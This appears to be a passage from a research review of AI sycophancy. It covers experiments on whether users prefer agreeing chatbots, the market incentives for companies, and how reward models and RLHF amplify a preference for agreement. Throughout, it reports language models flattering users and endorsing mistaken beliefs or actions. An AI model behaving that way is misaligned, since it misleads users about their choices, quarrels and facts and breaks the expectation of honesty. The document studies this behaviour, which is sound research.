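These differences are moderate. The published confidence intervals imply that willingness to return in the live chats had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the gap of 0.61 is about 0.31 standard deviations. The other three gaps in that column are also roughly 0.3. Hart and colleagues found 0.36 for people choosing articles, so agreement from a machine seems to appeal to people about as much as agreement in print. A randomly chosen user of the agreeing assistant would be more willing to return than a randomly chosen user of the other assistant about 59 percent of the time.

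In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written every reply. Participants gave higher ratings to replies they thought a person had written, but they were no less likely to be swayed by replies they thought came from an AI.

The replies also affected how people judged the quarrel. After the live chats, users of the agreeing assistant rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than users of the disapproving one, and 0.49 points less willing to make amends. When participants in the imagined disputes wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an agreeing one.

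The live experiment's weakness is its comparison assistant, which was instructed to disapprove of whatever the user had done, even though the researchers had asked for conflicts in which either person might be right. A user could reasonably rate this assistant low for being unfair, without especially liking agreement. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

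### What the 49 percent figure means

The best-known number from the same article is about models rather than users. Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often. The human advisers endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, so the models' rate would be about 58 percent. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* stated that a model is 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm a user's point of view.

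The models' endorsement rates on general advice questions were much higher, ranging from 77 to 94 percent, according to a preprint with the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). The average was about 87 percent, 48 percentage points above the human rate. The headline figure is therefore a gap in percentage points. In relative terms, the models were more than twice as likely as people to endorse what the user had done.

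Both rates leave out answers that took no clear side, which made up 69 percent of the human answers and between 57 and 86 percent of each model's. Counting those answers, people explicitly endorsed the user's action in about 12 percent of cases and the models in about 25 percent on average. The models were still about twice as likely to endorse it, but the gap was only 13 points.

The human advisers were newspaper columnists and Reddit users whose comments had won the most votes, and they may be blunter than a friend. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, and companies have since replaced most of them. The figure measures only how much those models agreed with users, so it doesn't show whether users liked the agreement.

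### Choosing between unlabeled assistants

Most of these experiments asked people to rate one assistant. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) instead had 500 Americans compare three. Each person described a personal situation and exchanged three rounds of messages about it with an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging assistant. All three ran on GPT-4o, had the same instructions on tone and formatting, and appeared in random order as Models A, B and C. Participants then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to.

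People chose the agreeing assistant 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The reported test statistic implies that they chose it 273 times and the other two 125 and 102 times. It therefore beat the runner-up by 2.2 to 1, close to the 1.92 to 1 that Hart and colleagues found for articles. Neither the topic nor the order in which people tried the assistants made a reliable difference.

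People who chose the agreeing assistant were especially likely to say that it had understood them best. They were also more likely than people who chose the challenging assistant to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that theirs gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that theirs gave the most objective advice.

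An experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, lead author of the 2009 meta-analysis, found a similar split between what people enjoyed and what they thought did them good. In their 2026 article in *Computers in Human Behavior*, they ask whether chatbots make people think less carefully or whether people's own wish for validation is to blame. According to Lee's (2026) Korean summary, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), 438 participants each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular chatbot with no added instructions.

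People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed talking to it more and were more willing to use it again. But those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. Similarly, the German students in the forum experiments replied more often to comments they disagreed with. Lee gives the direction of the differences between the chatbots but not their size, and points out that the experiment did not test whether anyone made a better decision afterward.

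The default chatbot had about the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and effort, which suggests that default chatbots already supply much of the agreement people want. The two chatbots' effects may still have differed. If the groups were the same size, each had about 146 people, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about a third of a standard deviation.

These two experiments offer evidence on whether people enjoy agreement or mistake it for quality, which newspaper sales could not show. The higher ratings for quality and trust in Cheng and colleagues' data fit either explanation. But people who mistook agreement for quality should say that the agreeing assistant gave better advice or taught them more. Ibrahim's participants gave other reasons, and Hall and Hart's participants said they learned more from the assistant they liked less. People seem to enjoy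 the agreement itself, at least on personal problems.

### Three weeks of agreement

People might enjoy a single conversation with an assistant only because it is new, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested longer use. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeing, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant, for three weeks. Those with an assistant had four conversations a week, on prompts about possibly unwise choices such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

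Most people still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the agreeing assistant than among users of the neutral one (d = 0.19). Users of the agreeing assistant were therefore nearly as inclined to ask it as to ask someone close to them. The difference between the two groups appeared early and lasted all three weeks. Compared with users of the neutral assistant, users of the agreeing one also felt better understood from the start, and this feeling grew faster, even though neither assistant remembered earlier conversations.

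These users became slightly less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they did not spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory outcome, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The three-week experiment also comes closest to showing whether people keep coming back. About 16 percent of participants with an assistant did not complete all 12 conversations, and the rate did not differ reliably between the three assistants. If people had found the challenging assistant hard to bear, more of its users should have dropped out. However, the researchers paid a bonus for finishing, and participants could not switch assistants, so unpaid users with a choice of assistants might be less patient.

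### Political conversations

Politics is closer to the subject matter of older selective exposure research. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. Participants consistently preferred, and chose to interact with, chatbots that agreed with them over ones that challenged their beliefs.

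In the first experiment described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, participants discussed gun control with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that disagreed, or one with no special instructions. They rated their opinion and their certainty before and after the conversation. The second experiment repeated this on other issues with 1,019 people.

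Rathje and colleagues found that brief conversations with agreeing chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while disagreeing chatbots had the opposite effect. In the Facebook experiment by Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, by contrast, seeing fewer like-minded posts for three months did not detectably change how extreme people's opinions were. A conversation may have more influence than a feed because the chatbot deals with one issue at a time and responds to the user's reasons. But the two results can both be right, because Rathje and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the conversations, when any effect should be largest.

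Agreeing chatbots also made participants more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, however, the agreeing assistant had no clear effect on how participants compared themselves with the average person (d = 0.06).

The third political experiment, with 1,183 people, was designed to separate the effects of facts and validation in an agreeable answer. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or opposed the user's view, and others validated or disagreed with the user without giving facts. The one-sided facts made opinions more extreme and certain, while the validation made the conversation enjoyable. In principle, a company could therefore please its customers by validating them, and harden their opinions less by leaving out the one-sided facts.

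### Do users notice?

A user who recognized sycophancy might discount it or look for a more honest assistant. But Rathje and colleagues found that people recognized bias only in chatbots that disagreed with them. They viewed those chatbots as highly biased and the agreeing ones as unbiased, although the researchers had instructed both to take a side.

Cheng and colleagues looked for signs of the same error in participants' descriptions of their assistant after the live chats. About 7 percent of those who had used the agreeing assistant described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8 percent of those who had used the disapproving one, a difference well within chance. This is a weak test because the researchers did not ask about bias at that point, and more than nine in ten people did not mention it either way. They did ask in the experiment that varied the stated source of the reply,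 and its result is more telling. Agreement had a stronger effect on the judgments of participants who considered the adviser objective.

People can still tell when an assistant is agreeing with them. At the end of the three-week experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants how much their assistant had validated and challenged them, and the answers matched how the assistants had been instructed to behave. So users apparently notice the agreement but don't see it as a defect, since someone who believes he behaved well will think an assistant that tells him so is correct.

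Seeing other answers does not seem to weaken this preference much. In the choice experiment, everyone had just read a neutral and a critical response to the same problem, and most still wanted to continue with the assistant that agreed. A warning might weaken it more. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people could lose trust in an assistant once they realize it would have agreed with anything, as they do with an insincere friend. Their own experiment does not test this, because participants finished their ratings before learning that the researchers had assigned the assistant's position.

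### What the experiments leave out

All four studies used questions about politics or personal problems, where people are likely to want agreement more than they do on practical questions. The results therefore probably overstate how much agreement matters to users across everything they ask an assistant.

Participants also never found out that the agreeing assistant was wrong. Most of the questions had no answer that could prove it wrong, and when the researchers had the forum's verdict, they didn't show it to participants. These experiments therefore cannot show whether people would still prefer an agreeing assistant after discovering that it had made an error.

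The assistants compared with the agreeing one were also unlike most commercial products. Ibrahim and colleagues made their neutral assistant by generating an ordinary answer and then having the model remove any validating language. This may have made the answers colder than those people usually get, despite the shared instructions on tone. The challenging assistants objected throughout the conversation, so users faced something much like the unbroken series of opposing statements that Frimer and colleagues' participants paid to avoid.

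An honest company would presumably sell something in between, an assistant that usually agrees because the user is usually right but objects when the user is wrong. None of these experiments included one. Hall and Hart's default chatbot, and the chatbot without special instructions in two of the political experiments, most closely resemble products people already use. Experiments that raised agreement above the default are better evidence of whether a company would gain by making its assistant agree more.

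### Being understood and being confirmed

Wanting a belief confirmed is selective exposure in the classic sense, but wanting to feel understood is not. A good friend can understand why someone shouted at his brother, sympathize, and still think he should apologize. An honest assistant could satisfy users who want that kind of understanding, but not users who want to hear that they were right to shout.

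Much of what Ibrahim and colleagues found suggests that users preferred the agreeing assistant because they wanted to feel understood. In an experiment with 391 people, participants rated the agreeing assistant higher than the neutral one for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for esteem support, meaning validation and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.73). The difference was smaller for certainty about what to do (d = 0.39) and close to zero for information (d = 0.07). Over the three weeks, users of the agreeing assistant felt no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one. They were more willing to turn to the assistant for advice, and feeling understood statistically accounted for 59 percent of that difference.

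In another of the experiments, 228 people said what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem. They wanted this kind of emotional and esteem support much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted information about equally from both. A company that relied on such a survey might build a well-informed but rather dry assistant and lose users to one that made them feel understood.

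Only the agreeing assistant actively affirmed what people said, so they may have felt understood because it agreed with them. "It understood me" is also a more respectable reason to give for preferring an assistant than "it took my side." To separate the effect of understanding from that of agreement, researchers would need to test an assistant that shows understanding while disagreeing.

Cheng and colleagues came close to this in their first experiment, which varied both the verdict and the tone of the replies. Warm replies opened with phrases such as "Hey there" and sounded like a close friend, while plain ones were more machine-like. The table, calculated from the estimates in the preprint, shows how much higher people rated each kind of reply than a plain, disapproving one.

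| Reply | Willingness to return | Quality | Moral trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproving, warm | +0.23 | +0.26 | +0.41 |
| Agreeing, plain | +0.83 | +0.64 | +0.61 |
| Agreeing, warm | +0.49 | +0.48 | +0.39 |

The plain, agreeing reply has the highest estimate in every column, so friendliness cannot explain the preference for agreement. But tone did affect the size of that preference. Agreement raised willingness to return by 0.83 points when both replies were plain, but by only 0.26 when both were warm. With warm replies, people also put about as much moral trust in the one that blamed them as in the one that excused them. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Cheng and colleagues found that only the result for moral trust was statistically reliable. A friendly opening also does little to show that the assistant has followed the user's account of the quarrel.

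The political experiments are closer to the classic case of selective exposure because participants already had opinions, which the chatbots supported or attacked. Even there, participants' enjoyment came from validation rather than from supporting facts. This fits poorly with Festinger's theory, which implies that people should welcome new facts that support their side. It fits better with the social verification theory of Hillman and colleagues, in which people want others to share their views partly in order to belong. In that theory, wanting agreement is hard to separate from wanting to feel understood, because having someone share your view is part of what makes you feel understood.

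A company's options would depend on which wish is stronger. If users mainly want to feel understood, a company could train its assistant to restate a user's side of a dispute accurately and acknowledge how he feels before telling him that he owes his brother an apology. It might then keep most of the customers a blunt assistant would lose. If users mainly want to be told they are right, this training would keep only a few of those customers.

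## Experiments in which extra agreement won no extra users

A company considering making its assistant more agreeable needs to know how the new version would do against the one it already sells. Two teams tested this in 2026 by adding agreement to an assistant that behaved much like an ordinary product. Neither found that users liked the extra agreement.

### Thirty decisions

The economists Conlon and Schwardmann studied practical decisions rather than quarrels. In March 2026, they recruited 1,510 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant made ten decisions, drawn at random from a list of 30. For example, they decided how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, how many dull counting jobs to take on at 25 cents each, and how much tax a hypothetical earner would owe. Most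 of the decisions involved real money.

Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then made about a third of the decisions without a chatbot. Before the rest, they talked for about three minutes with a chatbot that ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. One version was instructed to be friendly and brief, which made it much like the default assistant. The more sycophantic version had the same instructions plus one sentence telling it to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. The participant's opening message stated the leaning, so both versions always had something to agree with.

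Even the default-like version was sycophantic, with 62 percent of its arguments supporting the participant's leaning, compared with 77 percent for the more sycophantic version. Two conversations about the counting jobs illustrate the difference. When a man wanted to do a lot of them, the default-like chatbot warned him that repetitive counting takes longer than people expect, and he settled on 10 of the 20 available. When a woman wanted to do only a few, the more sycophantic chatbot told her this was sensible, and she did four.

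Conlon and Schwardmann used a language model to count the arguments. It agreed with human raters 79 percent of the time, slightly more often than the raters agreed with one another. By this measure, the default-like version was fairly typical of the 102 other models tested, and the more sycophantic version exceeded all of them. The experiment therefore compared roughly what people already use with something more agreeable than any company was selling.

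### Choosing the same chatbot again

After each decision that followed a chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable the chat had been and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a randomly selected 1 percent of participants. If that choice was for a different chatbot, the participant got the other model with the other instructions. Nobody knew beforehand whether their choice would count, so everyone had some reason to answer honestly.

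| | Usefulness (1 to 5) | Enjoyment (1 to 5) | Chose the same chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all chats | 3.52 | 3.51 | 65% |
| Effect of more sycophancy | −0.07 | −0.03 | −1.5 points |
| Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o | +0.18 | +0.12 | +5.6 points |

Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable. Repeat choices fell by 1.5 percentage points, and the standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −3.1 to +0.1 points. Chance could explain the drop, but a true increase is unlikely and would probably be no more than about a tenth of a point.

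With so little at stake, participants might have answered carelessly, which could have hidden a real preference. But they did distinguish between the models, choosing GPT-5.2 again more often than GPT-4o by a margin nearly four times the size of the sycophancy effect. To win these users, a company would have done much better to improve the model than to make it more agreeable.

The lower usefulness ratings make sense, because the more sycophantic chatbot mentioned fewer facts and, on problems with a correct answer, was less likely to give it. On decisions with no correct answer, it raised people's confidence in their choice by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the default-like version. People got the reassurance that the extra sentence was meant to provide, but were no keener to use the chatbot again.

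### Which decisions people wanted help with

Before each decision, Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants whether they would rather talk to an AI about it or save the conversation for a later decision. The total number of conversations stayed the same, so the answers show where people thought advice would be most valuable. As before, the researchers carried out one of these choices for 1 percent of participants.

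People were more likely to want help with complicated problems and problems that had a correct answer, such as the tax calculation. They were less likely to want it with moral decisions or decisions that depended on guessing what someone else would do. They also tended to ask for help with decisions where they later rated the conversation as more useful and enjoyable.

This is a problem for the idea that flattery attracts customers, since flattery is unsuitable in a tax calculation. However, the list of 30 decisions included no family quarrels or failing relationships, which people do take to chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys in which 12 percent of American teenagers and over 20 percent of young adults turned to a chatbot for personal support.

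### Advice that moved people closer together

The default-like chatbot brought the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, contrary to the common fear that sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already lean. Without a chat, the two groups' choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a chat, they were 0.22 standard deviations closer, about a fifth of the gap. Both groups moved by similar amounts.

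The more sycophantic chatbot removed nearly all of the advice's moderating effect. Choices ended up about as far apart as they would have been with no conversation.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked how a sycophantic chatbot would affect the gap. 82.3 percent expected it to widen, and only 10 percent expected it to narrow by as much as it did. The survey had just asked them whether the chatbot would be sycophantic, which may have made them think more about that risk.

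The 0.22 figure is probably a little too high because three of the decisions were yes-or-no choices, and someone who leans strongly toward yes can hardly move except toward no. When the researchers replaced those three choices with how certain people were, the gap narrowed by 0.13 rather than 0.22. They used this version to judge the forecasts.

The chatbot seems to have changed people's minds by raising points they had not considered. On problems with a correct answer, the default-like version reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. People moved further from their original leaning when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments and more facts. The balance of arguments predicted their choices better than flattery did.

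Conlon and Schwardmann looked for evidence that flattery helps people accept criticism, which a company might use to defend it, and found none. Opposing arguments had about the same influence whether or not the chatbot had also offered a lot of support. This is only suggestive, because the researchers did not vary support and opposing arguments separately.

### Users who discount flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann offer a simple model of how a sycophantic adviser can still bring people together. Two users have to choose a number, such as how much to invest. User i expects the best answer to be μᵢ, and d is +1 if she leans toward a higher number and −1 if she leans toward a lower one. The assistant has its own evidence, s, and sends the message m that maximizes

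−(m − s)² + 2βdm

The first term penalizes distance from the evidence and the second rewards agreement, with β measuring how sycophantic the assistant is. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

m = s + βd

The assistant therefore adds a fixed amount of slant in the direction the user favors. She doesn't know β exactly, but she knows from experience that it averages β̄. She subtracts that average and combines what is left with her own opinion:

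decision = (1 − w)μᵢ + w(m − β̄d)

w = σᵤ²/(σᵤ² + σₐ² + σ_β²)

The weight w depends on how uncertain she is about the answer (σᵤ²), how noisy the assistant's evidence is (σₐ²) and how much its sycophancy varies (σ_β²). If Δμ is the original gap between the two users, advice changes the gap by

w × [2(β − β̄) − Δμ]

Suppose one user is inclined to invest $700 of her $1,000 and another $300, while the evidence points to $500. Both give the assistant's advice the same weight as their own opinion, so w is one half.

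| | Assistant recommends | They invest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | | $700 and $300 | $400 |
| Slant of $100, and they expect $100 | $600 and $400 | $600 and $400 | $200 |
| Slant of $300, and they expect $100 | $800 and $200 | $700 and $300 | $400 |
| Slant of $100, and they expect none | $600 and $400 | $650 and $350 | $300 |
| Slant of $300, and they expect none | $800 and $200 | $750 and $250 | $500 |

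In the second row, both users correct for the flattery, work out the true figure of $500, and move halfway toward it. This resembles what happened with the default-like chatbot. In the third row, the assistant flatters more than the users are used to, and the extra flattery cancels the benefit, much as it did with the more sycophantic chatbot.

But the fourth row shows that the gap also narrows for users who fully believe the assistant, as long as its slant is small compared with their disagreement. The narrowing in the experiment is therefore not evidence that people discount flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's better argument is that frequent users should know what to expect. Among people who used AI at least weekly, the default-like chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 among the rest.

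The weekly users also found the conversations 0.43 standard deviations more useful, so another possible explanation is that they simply gave the advice more weight. The idea that people discount flattery is also hard to reconcile with the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, in which participants saw agreeing chatbots as unbiased and so had no reason to discount their agreement.

The model suggests why extra sycophancy might attract no extra users, though it does not include enjoyment or a choice between assistants. If users know how much an assistant flatters them, they can recover the same information from it as from an honest one. If they don't know, its advice is less useful to them. For instance, if σᵤ² is 2 and σₐ² is 1, users give the advice a weight of two thirds when its sycophancy is perfectly predictable, one half when σ_β² is 1, and one third when σ_β² is 3.

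### Four personalities for one model

Conlon and Schwardmann tested only the effect of making an assistant more agreeable. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) also tested making it less agreeable. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The default persona had no added instructions. The objective persona was told to put accuracy first, correct mistakes directly and hold its position unless the user offered a real reason to change it. The soft-sycophantic persona led with agreement and raised any concerns gently. The hard-sycophantic persona was told never to tell users they were wrong.

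The researchers first ran all four personas through standard tests. All four scored 53 to 54 percent on ordinary knowledge questions. They differed when a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, and on ELEPHANT, which measured how often each persona accepted a user's assumptions without question.

In the first of two studies with real users, 200 Americans each talked with one of the personas about three policies: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. They then rated the conversations on five-point scales. The table shows the test results alongside the ratings, which Naveed and Fain adjusted for topic and for participants' initial opinions, confidence and familiarity.

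| Persona | Accepted user's assumptions | Correct after repeated pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 81.9% | | |
| Default | 50% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 59% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 72% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People felt less respected by the objective persona and were less satisfied with it than with any of the others. They trusted it about half a point less than the default, although it was much better at sticking to correct answers. But they were no more satisfied with the two sycophantic personas than with the default. Satisfaction with both was slightly lower, by an amount well within chance.

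Naveed and Fain point out that nobody knowingly chose wrong answers over right ones. The tests measured accuracy, but the ratings came from policy discussions, where participants could seldom have caught an error. The objective persona was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise and to stop once it had made its point, so people may have disliked its curtness more than its independence.

The study was also too small to rule out modest gains from sycophancy. It had only about 50 people per persona, and the satisfaction comparisons in the table have margins of error of 0.26 to 0.30 points. The default persona averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, which left little room for any other persona to score higher. Conlon and Schwardmann's results do not have this ceiling problem, because their averages were close to 3.5.

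Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37 percent of discussions, whichever persona they had. They lost confidence after 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6 percent of those with the default, though this difference became statistically borderline after a correction for the number of outcomes tested.

In the other study, 198 people each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbors. They revised each draft after at least two rounds of feedback from their persona. People with the objective persona added about 15 words per email, compared with 7 to 9 for the others. A language model graded the final emails without being shown which persona had helped, and the grades were about the same in every group.

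These tasks were easy, and nearly two thirds of the writers described their English as advanced, so there was little room for honest criticism to help. The researchers report ratings of the assistant only for the policy discussions, so it is unclear whether people also disliked the objective persona when it was helping them get their money back.

### Why the experiments disagree

When the assistants are compared with the default, these results are mostly consistent with the experiments on quarrels and personal problems, in which people clearly preferred an agreeing assistant.

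| Experiment | Subject | Less agreement than the default | More agreement than the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Quarrels | Users liked it less | Not tested |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal problems | Users liked it less | Not tested |
| Hall and Hart | Relationship problems | Users liked it less | About the same |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy | Users liked it less | About the same |
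| Conlon and Schwardmann | Practical decisions | Not tested | Slightly worse |

The first two rows involve some judgment because neither experiment included a default assistant. The two teams instead used disapproving, neutral and challenging assistants, which are less agreeable than ordinary models.

The simplest explanation is that approval rises with agreement up to about the default level and then levels off. If so, agreeing less than the default should lower approval, and agreeing more should not raise it. All five experiments fit this pattern, but only Hall and Hart, and Naveed and Fain, tested both less and more agreement than the default, and both used small groups.

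Perhaps the effect depends on the subject instead, because people want validation about a quarrel but not about a tax bill. If so, extra agreement should win users on personal subjects even when the alternative is the default. Hall and Hart found no such gain with relationship problems, nor did Naveed and Fain with political opinions. Their groups were small enough to have missed a modest gain, so a large experiment on personal problems could still find one.

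Making an assistant more agreeable may not gain it much on personal subjects anyway, because the models that Cheng and colleagues tested already endorsed the user in the great majority of general advice answers that took a side. An assistant could agree more often or more warmly than that, but most users asking whether they were right would notice little difference.

The less agreeable assistants may have lost users for reasons that had little to do with agreement, such as seeming unfair or cold. If so, an assistant that disagreed just as often but was warm and attentive should lose few users.

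The evidence is mixed. Warmth seemed to shrink the advantage of agreement in Cheng and colleagues' experiment on tone, but the agreeing assistant still won easily in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment, where all three assistants had the same instructions on tone.

The experiments' results differ mostly because they used different comparison assistants. Those that found a strong preference compared the default assistant with a less agreeable one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with a more agreeable one. The topic probably also affects how much people mind losing agreement. It is much less clear whether they mind losing the agreement itself or the kindness that usually comes with it, which matters a lot to a company that wants to be honest without losing customers.

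*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026) describes an experiment, registered in May, that should help to separate the two. The plan was for 800 Americans to answer multiple-choice questions and then rate an AI's answers to the same questions. Each AI answer is randomly assigned to agree or disagree with the participant and to be correct or incorrect. The explanations all come from the same ten templates, so differences in warmth cannot account for the ratings.

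### The incentive to stay put

If approval does level off near the default, competition puts little pressure on companies to make their assistants more agreeable. A company that did so would make its assistant less accurate without gaining extra users. Preference data may also favor agreeable answers only weakly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the answers people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average, with many ties.

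Removing sycophancy could still lose a company users. Suppose two companies sell equally good assistants, and one replaces its default with something like the neutral assistant in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment. If people like the default about as much as they liked the agreeing assistant there, users who compared the two for discussing a personal problem would prefer the competitor's by more than two to one. The company's overall losses would be smaller, since people also use assistants for other things and seldom try two side by side. But the first company to make the change would be the only one losing users for it, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

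If satisfaction levels off as an assistant becomes more agreeable, users also do little to punish sycophancy. Naveed and Fain's participants were about as satisfied with a persona that kept the right answer under pressure 8.7 percent of the time as with one that kept it 59.6 percent of the time. A company that made its assistant more sycophantic by accident or for some other reason might not detect the mistake from satisfaction ratings. The backlash against GPT-4o shows that users do object eventually, at least when the change is large and sudden.

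Longer use could change these results in either direction. Conversations in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment lasted about three minutes, and those in Naveed and Fain's averaged between three and four exchanges. Over several months, users might notice a sycophantic assistant's errors, or they might become attached to it, as Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment suggests. The researchers also paid all these participants, who had less reason than subscribers to care whether the assistant was good.

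Nobody has found the point at which approval stops rising. Naveed and Fain's objective persona accepted users' assumptions 20 percent of the time and the default 50 percent, and they tested nothing in between. If approval levels off at 35 percent, a company could remove a good deal of sycophancy before its users minded. Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy are testing how people respond to several levels of sycophancy, which could locate that point.

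## How user preferences reach the models that companies release

Companies train models on people's ratings and try out new versions on their own customers, so a preference for agreement can change a model even if nobody at the company intends it to or knows how much agreement users like.

### From a rating to a new model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. It starts with a pre-trained model, which has learned to predict text, and trains it to imitate good answers. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI combines signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

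People cannot score millions of answers by hand, so companies train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict their judgments. Usually a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. In the standard Bradley-Terry method, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

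If raters pick an agreeing answer over a correcting one 55 percent of the time, the agreeing answer's score ends up higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

OpenAI then runs the new model through standard tests and safety checks, and has experienced staff talk to it. If the model looks like an improvement, the company runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users while others keep the old one. The company compares users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how much they use the product. Users' tastes can therefore affect both what a model learns and whether the company releases it.

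### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the early evidence that raters reward agreement. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which the AI company Anthropic had recorded which answer people found more helpful. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

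Sharma and colleagues also wrote messages in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. They compared corrections with persuasive answers that endorsed the mistake, each the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the persuasive answer higher 45 percent of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

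These raters had not written the messages and could not look anything up. They had no belief to defend, so their mistakes probably came from being persuaded rather than from wanting agreement. A company could therefore make a model sycophantic by training it on the judgments of people who wanted the right answer.

Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the researchers generated up to 32 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, the chosen answers less often followed users' wrong hints or repeated their mistakes. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and tailored its feedback more to whether they liked the work. It was already sycophantic before that stage, so the earlier training must have contributed.

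Researchers at Meta later found that the preference for agreement varies a lot between datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they reexamined Anthropic's data along with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from competing models, and Community Alignment, which collected judgments in five countries to study people with different values. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the one it beat.

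| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59 percent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 percent in the third. Often it deserved to win because the user was right. Its wins are more worrying when the user made an invalid claim about morality or a personal relationship. In those cases, its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, but it lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters are the most like ordinary customers, and the result there fits the experiments in which people discussing their own quarrels preferred the assistant that took their side.

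### How training can amplify a weak preference

A small advantage in the ratings can become a large one in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze training that seeks high scores but penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behavior. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its score:

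new probability = original probability × e^(βr)/Z

Here β measures how strongly training favors high-scoring answers, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model originally endorses a user's false belief 30 percent of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.20 higher than every correction, as in the 55 percent example. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.20β). The model would endorse the false belief 34 percent of the time if β is 1, 54 percent if it is 5, and 76 percent if it is 10. A model that originally did so 1 percent of the time would reach only 7 percent with β at 10, so a model that strongly favors the correct answer before training has some protection.

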